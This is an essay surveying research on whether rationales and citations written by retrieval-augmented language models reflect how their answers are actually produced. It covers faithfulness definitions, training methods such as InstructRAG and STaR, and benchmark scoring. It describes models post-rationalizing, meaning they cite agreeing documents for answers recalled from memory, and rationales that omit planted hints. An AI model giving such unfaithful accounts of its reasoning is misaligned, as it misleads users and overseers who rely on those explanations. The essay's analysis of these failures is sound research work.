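# Whether rationales that language models write over retrieved passages reflect how their answers are produced

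## What it means for a rationale to be faithful

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages from a document collection and places them beside the question in a language model's input, and the model then writes an answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their system searched 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia and passed the best matches to BART, a text-generating network with 400 million parameters. They called the document index "non-parametric memory" and the network's weights "parametric memory". "Parametric memory" has since become the usual name for information a model learned in training and can state without any passage.

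RAG is appealing partly because people can inspect an index and replace it when the world changes, which is hard to do with weights. But the system still uses knowledge stored in its weights. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of real user questions, it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage held the answer. A system that could only copy from passages would have scored zero. The model could even draw on both sources within a single book title. When it wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, one passage strongly influenced the first distinctive word of *The Sun Also Rises*, but no particular passage mattered much after that. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the model was finishing the title from memory. They gave BART the opening words without any passages, and it completed the title.

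Later models remember much more. In *InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024), the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct scored 69.4% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA without retrieval. A correct answer from a RAG system is therefore weak evidence that the system used the passages it retrieved.

*InstructRAG* also provides an example of a rationale over passages. For each training question, Wei and colleagues showed the model the retrieved documents and the correct answer, and asked it to identify the useful documents and "explain how the contents lead to the answer". The resulting rationale is a short piece of ordinary prose. For a question about the capital of Germany, the model might write that document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, that document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife and does not help, and that the answer is therefore Berlin.

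They used these texts in two ways. The first was to put a few question-and-rationale pairs in the prompt as examples for the model to imitate, without changing its weights. The second was supervised fine-tuning, further training that adjusts the weights so that the model learns to reproduce given outputs, here the rationales. In both cases, the model answers a new question by writing a rationale that contains the answer. The rationale is therefore a kind of chain of thought, the general term for reasoning text that a model writes before or while reaching its answer, with or without passages.

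Wei and colleagues present such rationales as making answers easier to verify, and in one respect they do. A reader can open document 1, look for the sentence about Berlin, and check whether the document supports the answer. This check doesn't show whether the model got its answer from the document. The terms for discussing that question come from work on explanation that appeared a month before RAG.

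### Plausibility, support and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Their example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a text generator attached to a model and trained on human-written explanations. The generator learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing ties those reasons to the model's decision. Such an explanation may be the worst kind when, for example, a judge takes it for the grounds of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

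Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who already understood how the model reached its decision would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations improve people's performance does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights do not show how the system produced its output. A rationale could help readers in the same way just by being vaguer when the model was guessing.

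They also object to yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. They would rather ask how faithful a kind of explanation is for particular models, tasks and ranges of inputs.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, divide faithfulness into four requirements. First, each step must be causally relevant, so negating it should change the answer. Second, the conclusion must depend causally on the stated reasoning and not on some ulterior factor. Third, the account must be complete, meaning that it includes the critical causes but not necessarily every internal computation. Fourth, the reasoning must be sound by the ordinary standards of logic or law. Soundness is an odd fit, because Barez and colleagues grant that it is not strictly required, since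 a model can itself reason badly, yet they count all four as jointly necessary. A rationale that accurately reports bad reasoning is faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, so it seems better to treat the quality of the reasoning separately.

A passage supports a statement if the statement follows from it. Unlike faithfulness, support is a relation between two texts, so one can check it without knowing anything about the model that paired them. Researchers usually automate the check with a natural language inference classifier, which judges whether one text entails another.

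A good part of the RAG literature also uses "faithfulness" for the extent to which a cited document supports a statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) point out this use in earlier work, where it is called "answer faithfulness", in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), an audit of citation metrics, still describes answers whose citations do not support their claims as having a "faithfulness gap". A system can score perfectly on faithfulness in this sense without having taken anything from its passages. The word is more useful in its older sense, the match between an explanation or citation and what caused the answer.

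Wallat and colleagues carry the older meaning over to citations. A citation links a statement to a document, and they call it faithful under three conditions:

- the document is among those that the system retrieved;
- the document supports the claim behind the statement;
- the document causally affected that claim.

The "claim behind the statement" is the full proposition. In an answer about penguins, the cited snippet may be the single word "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. An earlier version of the definition, in Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, applied the conditions to the snippet itself. Using the full claim is better because the cited snippets in their data had a median length of four tokens (words or pieces of words), and a document can easily contain a snippet that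 short by chance. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) builds on the same definition and calls the causal condition a critical assumption that nobody has verified.

A faithful citation thus has to meet both the support condition and the causal condition, but only the causal condition applies to rationales. If a model misreads a passage, bases its answer on the misreading and gives that misreading as its reason, the rationale is faithful even though the passage does not support the answer.

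### The capital of Germany

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the definition with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 contains "Berlin has the best night-life". A document 3 that gives Bonn as the capital, much like one in a variant of their example, can be used to illustrate a plain error.

| What the model does | What the reader sees | Does the cited document support the answer? | Is the citation faithful? |
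|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the answer from document 1 and cites it | The capital of Germany is Berlin [1] | Yes | Yes |
| Recalls the answer from memory, then cites document 1 because it agrees | The capital of Germany is Berlin [1] | Yes | No |
| Recalls the answer, then cites document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin" | The capital of Germany is Berlin [2] | No | No |
| Answers Berlin and cites document 3, which gives Bonn | The capital of Germany is Berlin [3] | No | No |

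A model that took its answer from document 1 and a model that answered from memory produce the same output. Wallat and colleagues call the second model's behaviour post-rationalization, meaning that it has the answer first and then attaches a citation that fits. Checking whether the cited document supports the answer will catch the night-life and Bonn citations but not the post-rationalized one, because document 1 does support the answer. They think a system that answers from memory should leave out the citation or list "model memory" as its source.

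Some systems post-rationalize by design, writing the answer first and then searching for documents that agree with it. Their citations may be accurate, but they cannot be faithful, because the documents played no part in producing the answer. When a model writes the answer and citations together, it may have taken the answer from the documents, or it may have recalled the answer from memory and cited a document that agrees. Asking for a rationale does not settle which happened, since the model could write "document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, so the answer is Berlin" in either case.

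To find out which history is the true one, somebody has to intervene. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, treat a citation as making two claims, that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it, and they test the claim about production by editing the passages. They replace a value that appears in both the passages and the answer, typically a date, with a false one, and ask the question again. A model that gives the false value was following the passages, and one that repeats the original value was relying on memory. Across six open models with between 0.5 and 14.8 billion parameters, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of those remembered claims still carried a citation. (Wallat and colleagues, who planted answer words in other documents,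 saw a model cite the doctored text in up to 57% of comparable cases.)

Abbas and colleagues also report that a natural language inference checker did no better than chance at telling remembered claims from claims taken from the passages. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because after the edit no passage contains the remembered value, so a competent checker should have noticed that the citation didn't support the claim. The Berlin example provides a stronger argument than the experiment because in ordinary use the passage and the memory agree, and then even a perfect check for support can't tell which one a claim came from.

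It is harder to define "used" when a model could get the same answer from either a passage or its memory. Wallat and colleagues propose that if someone alters the relevant information in a document that the model faithfully cited, either the statement should change or the model should reach it by another route, perhaps through other evidence or memory. Because of the second possibility, altering a document can fail to reveal that the model used it. For example, a model might take "Berlin" from document 1, but fall back on memory when an experimenter changes the document to read "Hamburg". Its original citation was faithful, but because its answer stays the same, the value-swapping test would count the claim as remembered, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. Knowing an answer also does not show that the model produced it from memory. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models Abbas and colleagues tested,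 followed the altered passage for 191 of the 220 claims that it could also produce without any passages.

### Three questions about a rationale

A rationale has more parts than a citation, which only points to a source, so it can mislead in more ways. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness within a chain of reasoning from faithfulness to the evidence, meaning whether the cited passage is the one the model used to produce the answer.

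Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a diagram that makes the parts easier to see. Call the prompt P, the written reasoning C and the answer A. Information can travel from P through C to A, or it can take a shortcut from P straight to A. They ask three things of the reasoning:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. Someone who has only the reasoning is left with little uncertainty about the answer.
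- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Once one has the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no further information about the answer, so nothing relevant has gone around it.
- **Necessity:** A depends causally on C. Changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The three are logically independent. For instance, the written reasoning can determine the answer even when the model takes the shortcut and would have given the same answer without that reasoning. Necessity also differs from the other two because reading transcripts cannot establish it. Testing it requires altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

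With retrieval, the prompt holds the passages as well as the question, and the diagram leaves out parametric memory, which is stored in the weights. It therefore helps to ask three simpler questions. The first is whether the passages caused the answer, which an experimenter can test by changing them. The second is whether the written rationale caused the answer, which the experimenter can test by editing or deleting the rationale while keeping the passages fixed. The third is whether the rationale reports what influenced the answer. To test this, the experimenter needs a cause they already know about, usually because they planted it, and checks whether the rationale mentions it.

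A rationale can help cause an answer without reporting what else caused it, as a small example from Barez and colleagues shows. A model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It works out the third side as 13 cm and adds the three lengths to get 30 cm. If someone adds a false line to the prompt giving the total as 32 cm, the model may copy that total into its last step and conclude 32 cm, without mentioning where the number came from. The planted line, which is input text just as a retrieved passage is, has then caused the answer. The written steps may well have caused it too, if the model takes the 32 from its own last step.

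Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found this pattern in real models. They added hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion, to multiple-choice questions and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer but the reasoning never mentioned it. A test that checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint would count all of these cases as unfaithful. Yet when they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of these cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. A further analysis confirmed that part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the reasoning that never mentioned it.

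The reverse is just as conceivable. A model may write a chain of facts from memory, attribute them to document 1, and then rely on that chain to reach its answer. Deleting the chain would make the answer wrong, but rewriting document 1 would change neither the chain nor the answer. The rationale caused the answer in this case, but the passages did not, and the attribution to document 1 is false.

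Researchers disagree about how much an omission should count against a rationale's faithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava hold that a rationale has to compress a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences, so leaving out a hint may be incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues count disclosing critical causes as part of faithfulness, though they do not require a rationale to report every internal step. Part of this disagreement is over what "faithfulness" means. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that different measures of faithfulness give divergent results on the same data, and the differing definitions help explain why. Whether an omission is called incomplete or unfaithful makes little difference to someone using the rationale to check the answer, because a reader who sees only the worked steps to 32 cm has no reason to look for the planted sentence.

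## How models are trained on rationales they write themselves

Question-answering datasets usually pair each question with a correct answer but no explanation. Paying people to write explanations is slow and expensive, so in Wei and colleagues' method, InstructRAG, the model writes them. An invented question makes the method easier to follow.

### One question, from dataset to finished model

Suppose a training set contains the question "Which river does Tower Bridge in London cross?" and the answer "Thames". A search system returns some passages. Wei and colleagues use the top five for most of their benchmarks, but three are enough here:

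- Document 1 describes the Tower Bridge in Sacramento, California, which crosses the Sacramento River.
- Document 2 states that Tower Bridge in London crosses the Thames near the Tower of London.
- Document 3 covers the London bridge's construction and its opening in 1894, without naming the river.

The model receives the three documents, the question and the answer "Thames", and has to explain how the useful documents lead to that answer. The prompt also has an instruction for failed searches: if no document agrees with the answer, the model should explain the answer from its own knowledge and leave the documents out. Here the search succeeded, and the model might write:

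> Document 2 is useful because it states that Tower Bridge in London crosses the Thames. Document 1 is about a bridge of the same name in Sacramento, and document 3 covers only the construction of the London bridge. The answer is therefore the Thames.

By default the same model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct, writes the rationales and then learns from them, which is why Wei and colleagues call them "self-synthesized". A different model can also write the rationales, and Wei and colleagues tried one with 70 billion parameters.

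Next, a program checks whether the rationale contains the string "Thames". Across the five benchmarks, the correct answer appeared in 98% of the rationales for questions where at least one passage contained it, and in 89% of all rationales. Wei and colleagues call this a sanity check and leave filtering to future work, so their procedure doesn't remove the 11% of rationales that fail.

Passing the check doesn't show much either, because the prompt had just supplied the word "Thames", and finding it in the output mainly confirms that the model followed instructions. A rationale claiming that document 3 names the river would also pass. Wei and colleagues give an example of a correct answer attached to wrong reasoning. Asked where Catherine Tishem was born, the model correctly answers Norwich, but its rationale takes one document to imply that she was not born there and another to imply that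 she was born in Antwerp. It then ends, "Based on the above information, the answer is Norwich." They use the example to show that a second language model, acting as judge, can catch what string matching misses, and they suspect that correct answers of this kind come from parametric memory.

After the check, the rationale replaces the answer in the training set. The pair "Tower Bridge question, Thames" becomes "Tower Bridge question, rationale", and the answer now appears only within the rationale. Wei and colleagues then use the new pairs either as examples in a prompt or as fine-tuning data.

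In the prompting version, the prompt contains two example pairs by default, followed by a new question and its documents. To save memory, the examples omit the documents that their rationales discuss. For example, a rationale might mention that "document 2" names the Thames, but the prompt would not include that document. The model can learn the form of a rationale from these examples, but it cannot check whether the rationale matches its sources.

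In the fine-tuning version, the three documents and the question form the input, and the rationale is the output to learn. The training objective is

max_θ E[log p_θ(r | q, D)], with the pairs (q, r) drawn from T⁺.

The symbols have these meanings:

- q is the question, here the one about Tower Bridge.
- D is the set of retrieved documents.
- r is the rationale, including the answer inside it.
- θ stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts.
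- p_θ(r | q, D) is the probability that a model with those weights assigns to exactly the text r, given the question and the documents.
- T⁺ is the training set after rationales have replaced the answers, and E is the average over it.

Because a language model produces one token at a time, the log-probability of a rationale is a sum over its tokens:

log p_θ(r | q, D) = Σ_t log p_θ(r_t | q, D, r_<t)

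Here r_t is the token at position t and r_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. Each token has equal weight in the sum. The river's name accounts for two of the 44 words in the example above, so nearly all of the training is on the wording of the explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning for RAG, which Wei and colleagues use as a baseline, maximises log p_θ(a | q, D) instead, where a is just the answer "Thames".

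The prompt includes the correct answer only while the model is writing its training data, not during fine-tuning or at test time. If a user asks which river the Chain Bridge in Budapest crosses, the finished model gets documents and a request to answer from its own knowledge and the information provided. It has to write a rationale that gives the Danube as the answer. The answer has no separate field, so the scoring program searches the whole rationale for the correct string.

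The fine-tuned model thus learns to write rationales without seeing the answer, from examples whose author had seen it. The Tower Bridge rationale reads as if its author had searched the documents and found the river, but the author started from the river and looked for a document that named it. The rationale isn't false, since document 2 does name the Thames. But it justifies an answer its author already knew, and the fine-tuned model learns to write such justifications as though it were searching for the answer.

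### Explaining an answer after failing to find it

Researchers trained models on their own rationales before applying the technique to retrieved passages. In *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on its own reasoning about arithmetic, school mathematics and everyday knowledge. They started with a handful of worked examples and had the model write a rationale and an answer for each training question. They then fine-tuned the original model on the rationales that ended in the correct answer and used the improved model to write the next batch.

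This loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from the questions it keeps getting wrong. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues marked the correct option in the prompt and asked for a rationale again, a step they call rationalization. In one of their examples, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. If the new rationale reached the marked answer, they added it to the training data without the mark, "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint".

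On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about everyday knowledge, STaR's final model trained on rationales written without seeing the answer for 78.2% of the questions, and on rationalizations, which were written after seeing it, for another 8.5%. InstructRAG shows the model that writes the rationales the answer to every question, while STaR did so only for questions the model had failed.

Zelikman and colleagues also explain how their filter relates to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Let x be the question, y the correct answer, and r̂ and ŷ the rationale and answer that the model produces. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward rises fastest in the direction

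E[1(ŷ = y) ∇ log p(ŷ, r̂ | x)],

where 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Wrong attempts are multiplied by zero and drop out, just as they do when a filter discards them. Fine-tuning on the successes is therefore an approximation to rewarding correct answers. Rationalization changes where the attempts come from. An unaided rationale is a draw from p(r | x), and a rationalization is a draw from p(r | x, y), with the answer already given.

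Because the filter checks only the final answer, rationales with bad reasoning can pass it. With five options, a model that guesses is right about a fifth of the time. In some runs Zelikman and colleagues left hints visible in the training examples, and the model seems to have learned that the marked option is always right. Asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that the answer was the train station, which the dataset labelled as correct. Many other rationalizations followed a set form: the answer must have some property, this option has it, therefore this is the answer. Zelikman and colleagues thought this looked more like "template-matching" than reasoning.

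Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations by how well they justified the correct answer. The crowdworkers preferred STaR's rationales to human-written ones, but the human-written ones were poor. One explained why fungus grows in caves with "Rivers flow trough valleys". This kind of ranking measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Zelikman and colleagues doubt that anyone can guarantee a match between a rationale and what happens inside the model, because a model could settle on an answer at once and then write a rationale to justify it.

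### When GPT-4 writes the training text

Some methods with "self" in their names rely on a different model for their training text. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to insert short labels, called reflection tokens, into its answers instead of prose explanations. The labels record whether a search is needed, whether a passage is relevant, how far it supports the sentence just written, and how useful the whole response is on a scale of one to five. The finished model assesses its own writing, but it learned how from GPT-4. Asai and colleagues collected between 4,000 and 20,000 GPT-4 judgements of each type and trained a critic, a 7-billion-parameter copy of Llama 2, to imitate them. The critic's labels matched GPT-4's more than 90% of the time for most types of label. The critic then labelled a large collection of answers, and a second model learned to reproduce the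 answers and labels together. The loss, the error that training reduces, excluded the retrieved passages, so the second model did not learn to recite them.

The answers in that collection existed before any passages were retrieved for them. For each sentence, the critic decided whether passages would help, a retriever fetched some, and the critic judged whether they supported the sentence. In the finished training text, the passage comes before the sentence, as though the sentence were based on it. Similarly, InstructRAG's rationales start from a known answer.

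When the trained Self-RAG model answers a question, it reads each passage before drafting a separate continuation for it. It then ranks the drafts by their probability plus a weighted score for favourable labels. Even so, a label of "fully supported" can be correct for a sentence that the model recalled from memory rather than took from the passage.

*Improving Retrieval Augmented Language Model with Self-Reasoning* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), published at the AAAI conference in 2025, presents a framework from Baidu that trains Llama 2 models to write three things in one pass. The model first judges whether the documents are relevant and gives reasons. It then quotes key sentences, with a reason for citing each one, and finally writes an analysis and a short answer. GPT-4 wrote the "reasoning trajectories" used for training, so Xia and colleagues' description of them as generated by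 the model itself is true only of the finished system.

Xia and colleagues filtered this text much more strictly than Wei and colleagues filtered theirs. They kept 2,000 of 10,000 trajectories, discarding those that reached a wrong answer or whose citations scored too low on an automatic check for support. They also paired questions with documents retrieved for other questions, to teach the model to recognise useless documents. They trained the model in stages because the 13-billion-parameter model made more mistakes on long trajectories. It learned the relevance judgements first, then the citations as well, and then the whole sequence. The objective is again to maximise the likelihood of the text.

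Neither filter examines how GPT-4 reached its answers. Even if GPT-4's rationales described its reasoning perfectly, Llama 2 could learn to write the same words and still reach its own answers differently.

*Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still used text of this kind for training. GPT-4o mini received each question with its correct answer and supporting documents, and wrote numbered steps ending in the answer. In one example, about where the director of the film *Ronnie Rocket* was born, the steps give David Lynch as the director and Missoula, Montana, as his birthplace, without mentioning which document either fact came from. Dream-7B, the model trained on these steps, is a diffusion language model, which can fill in the positions of a text out of order. It could in principle fill in "Montana" before the steps that appear above it.

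### Rewarding the answer

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example rationales. The model attempts each question several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a model that writes its own search queries. Given the Tower Bridge question, the model writes some reasoning and then a search query between special markers. The system runs the search and pastes the results into the text. The model then continues, and can search again or give an answer.

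The reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 if it does not. Jin and colleagues maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),

where x is the question and y is the whole attempt, including the searches, and r(x, y) is the reward. The model in training is π_θ, and π_ref is a fixed reference copy. D_KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the penalty for drifting. As in Self-RAG, retrieved text does not count towards the loss.

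One of the algorithms they use, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns reward R_i, its score is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the model makes five attempts at the Tower Bridge question and three are right. Each correct attempt scores about 0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. The score applies to every token the model wrote in that attempt, so the reasoning gets the same credit as the answer. An attempt in which the model remembers the Thames, runs a needless search and then credits document 2 earns as much as one in which it learned the river's name from document 2. If all five attempts are correct, none of them beats the average and the reward has no effect on the text.

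Jin and colleagues deliberately put few constraints on what the model writes. Their instructions let it answer straight away if it needs no outside knowledge, and they don't reward it for following a format. But when the model neither searches nor answers, their program inserts the line "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." A reader of the transcript could easily mistake this for the model's own reflection.

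*ReSearch* (2025) describes another search agent trained by reinforcement learning without supervised data on reasoning steps, and reports that reflection and self-correction emerged during training.

Other methods also reward the evidence the model writes down. In *R-Search* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model collects the relevant facts from its searches before it answers. A frozen model from a different family, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then answers the question from that evidence. The total reward is the sum of the word overlap between the first model's answer and the correct one, the same measure for Llama's answer, and a bonus for correct format. The model is instructed to preserve the original wording of its sources, but none of the three rewards measures whether it did. Llama may also not need the evidence for an easy question, since it can probably name the river under Tower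 Bridge without any.

EviOmni, from Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Extract Rational Evidence via Reinforcement Learning for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses the model itself for a similar test. The model reasons about the passages and then extracts a short piece of evidence. During training it answers the question three times:

- from the passages and the reasoning, with the extract hidden;
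- from the extract alone, with the passages and the reasoning hidden;
- from all of them together.

The reward averages the quality of these answers and adds terms for format and length. The length term favours a short extract and a rationale that is long relative to it, on the theory that longer reasoning is more likely to catch every clue. The second answer is the most informative of the three because the model has the extract but not the passages. But the model can still see the question and draw on its memory, so it may answer well without using the extract.

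*Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, May 2026), a successor, shows how much can depend on what a model sees while it provides the training signal. The method alternates rounds of GRPO with rounds in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. After each GRPO round, the model makes five attempts at each question, and a correct one is picked, preferably the one with the fewest searches. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the search queries from that attempt, while the student sees only the question. The student writes its own attempt, and training moves its predictions, token by token, towards the teacher's.

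Liang and colleagues withhold the passages and the answer from the teacher because a teacher that could see the answer would favour text that skips the search, and the student would learn to answer without evidence. In InstructRAG, by contrast, the documents are always in the input, so the model can't learn to skip retrieval, though it could still learn to ignore what the documents contain.

The methods compare as follows:

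| Method | Who writes the explanatory text for training | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG, Wei and colleagues | The model itself, shown every correct answer | Text like the rationales |
| STaR, Zelikman and colleagues | The model itself, shown the answer where it had failed | Text like the rationales that reached the correct answer |
| Self-RAG, Asai and colleagues | A critic model that imitates GPT-4's labels | Text and labels like those in the training set |
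| Self-reasoning, Xia and colleagues | GPT-4 | Text like the trajectories that passed the filters |
| Search-R1, Jin and colleagues | The model itself, in each attempt | An exactly correct final answer |
| R-Search, Zhao and colleagues | The model itself, in each attempt | A correct answer, evidence that lets another model answer, and format |
| EviOmni, Zhao and colleagues | The model itself, in each attempt | Correct answers with parts of the text hidden, length and format |
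| Search-E1, Liang and colleagues | The model itself, in each attempt | A correct answer, then agreement with a copy that saw successful queries |

### What the objectives leave open

As in the Berlin example, a model that reads the river's name in document 2 and a model that recalls it could write the same rationale word for word. If they assign the rationale the same probability, InstructRAG's objective has the same value for both, because it depends only on the question, the documents and the text. An exact-match reward is also the same for both, since both answer "Thames". Likelihood training favours text that resembles the examples, and an answer reward favours correct answers, but neither measures whether the text describes the computation that produced the answer.

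The likelihood objective does have a part that looks as if it might tie the answer to the explanation. If e is the explanation and a is the answer at the end of it, the log-probability of the rationale splits in two:

log p_θ(r | q, D) = log p_θ(e | q, D) + log p_θ(a | q, D, e)

The second term is the probability of the answer given the question, the documents and the explanation. The model can make this term large by using "Thames" in its own explanation, document 2, or information stored in its weights. Throughout training, it can therefore still take the shortcut from prompt to answer that Jia and colleagues drew in their diagram, bypassing the explanation.

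Rewarding correct answers may indirectly favour honest reasoning on hard questions. If a question requires facts from two passages that the model doesn't already know, attempts that work through both passages should succeed more often, and training will reinforce them. The written reasoning may then become a real cause of the answer. It still need not be an accurate report, since the reward depends on the final answer and not on whether the statements about the documents are true. The pressure is also weakest on questions that the model can already answer from memory, where it is most likely to have the answer first and find a document for it afterwards.

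## What the benchmark gains show

Wei and colleagues tested InstructRAG on five question-answering benchmarks, with passages from Wikipedia. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA ask for a single fact, and many of those in PopQA are about little-known people and works. Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining facts from more than one article, and those in ASQA are ambiguous and have several correct answers. The scores below are all percentages for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-Instruct.

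| How the model answers | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 22.8 | 69.4 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 30.6 |
| Passages only | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.4 | 40.0 |
| Passages, plus example answers in the prompt | 63.1 | 74.2 | 60.1 | 45.3 | 42.6 |
| Passages, plus example rationales in the prompt (InstructRAG) | 64.2 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 50.4 | 44.7 |
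| Passages, after fine-tuning on plain answers | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
| Passages, after fine-tuning on rationales (InstructRAG) | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 47.6 |

Fine-tuning on rationales gives the best score in every column. Wei and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 8.3% over the best baseline, which compares the last row with the row above it. The relative gain ranges from 2.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 16.1% on Natural Questions. The average gain is 4.8 percentage points.

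Plain fine-tuning was the best trained baseline, but not a strong one. On PopQA and Natural Questions, it scored slightly below the same model given passages without any training. InstructRAG's average relative gain is about 6.1% over the best baseline on each benchmark, where the baselines include the untrained model with example answers in its prompt.

### One matching string is enough

On four of the benchmarks, the scoring program counts an answer as correct if the right string appears anywhere in the output. On ASQA, it reports the share of acceptable answers that appear in the output. Both methods favour models that write more. For example, a model asked which river Tower Bridge in London crosses might write that document 2 mentions the Thames and document 1 the Sacramento River, and then conclude that the answer is the Sacramento River. The program would mark this as correct because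 the output contains "Thames". A model fine-tuned on plain answers writes only a few words, so it has one chance to produce the right string. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that longer outputs tend to score higher.

Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the outputs on Natural Questions, because a judge can accept a correct answer in different words. Fine-tuning on rationales led plain fine-tuning by 9.1 points under string matching (65.7 against 56.6) and by 4.6 points under the judge (69.7 against 65.1). Both scores were higher under the judge, but plain fine-tuning gained about twice as much, presumably because short answers often failed the string match on wording alone. About half of the lead on this benchmark therefore came from the scoring method. They did not run the judge on the other four benchmarks.

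The judge is a better test of whether the answer is right, but not of whether the rationale matches the documents, because its prompt contains the question, the correct answer and the rationale but not the passages. It could detect the contradiction in the Catherine Tishem example, but not a sentence wrongly attributed to document 3.

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2025; a different Wei) provide a fairer comparison in *AlignRAG*, because the alternative to InstructRAG also writes out its reasoning. They reran InstructRAG on three somewhat newer models as a baseline for their own method, in which a second model criticises a rationale so that the first can revise it. They also tested the same three models reasoning step by step over the passages without extra training. Averaged over the same five benchmarks, InstructRAG scored higher than this untrained reasoning by 3.3 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 2.5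 on Qwen2.5-14B and 2.7 on Llama-3.1-8B.

The gain thus holds on other models when both methods write at length, though it is smaller than the original 4.8 points. Even this smaller gain may overstate the benefit of the rationales, because the competing method was not trained on these benchmarks and any fine-tuning might have produced some of the difference. The rerun also did not reproduce InstructRAG's original score on 2WikiMultiHopQA, reaching between 45.1% and 47.3% instead of 57.2%. This may be partly because Wei, Zhou and colleagues retrieved five passages per question instead of ten.

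On HotpotQA and SQuAD, two benchmarks outside the training data, InstructRAG averaged only 24.9% to 28.4% in the rerun. Those benchmarks are probably just harder. With Llama-3.1-8B, InstructRAG lost 32 points on them, while an untrained method in which the model revises its own answers lost more than 40.

### Where the gain comes from

Wei and colleagues also varied how they produced the training text, and measured the effect on PopQA and ASQA.

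| Text used for fine-tuning | PopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 61.0 | 43.8 |
| A template that lists the documents containing the answer | 59.6 | 46.3 |
| Rationales written without the passages | 64.5 | 45.2 |
| Rationales written without the correct answer | 65.2 | 46.4 |
| Rationales written with both | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Rationales written with both, by a 70-billion-parameter model | 67.0 | 49.1 |

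The most revealing rationales are those written without passages. The model writing them got only the question and the answer, and had to explain the answer from memory. For Tower Bridge, it might have written that the bridge stands beside the Tower of London, which is on the Thames. These rationales can't describe how the passages lead to the answer, because the model that wrote them never saw the passages. Yet training on these rationales kept 3.5 of the 5.2 points gained on PopQA and 1.4 of the 3.8 gained on ASQA.

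On PopQA, about two-thirds of the gain did not depend on the rationale writer having read the passages. That part could come from recalling related facts before answering, from longer outputs, or from both. The trained model may still use its passages, which were in its input during training and often contain the facts that the rationale mentions. But the higher score isn't evidence that the model learned from demonstrations of how to reason from documents, since most of the gain remains without them.

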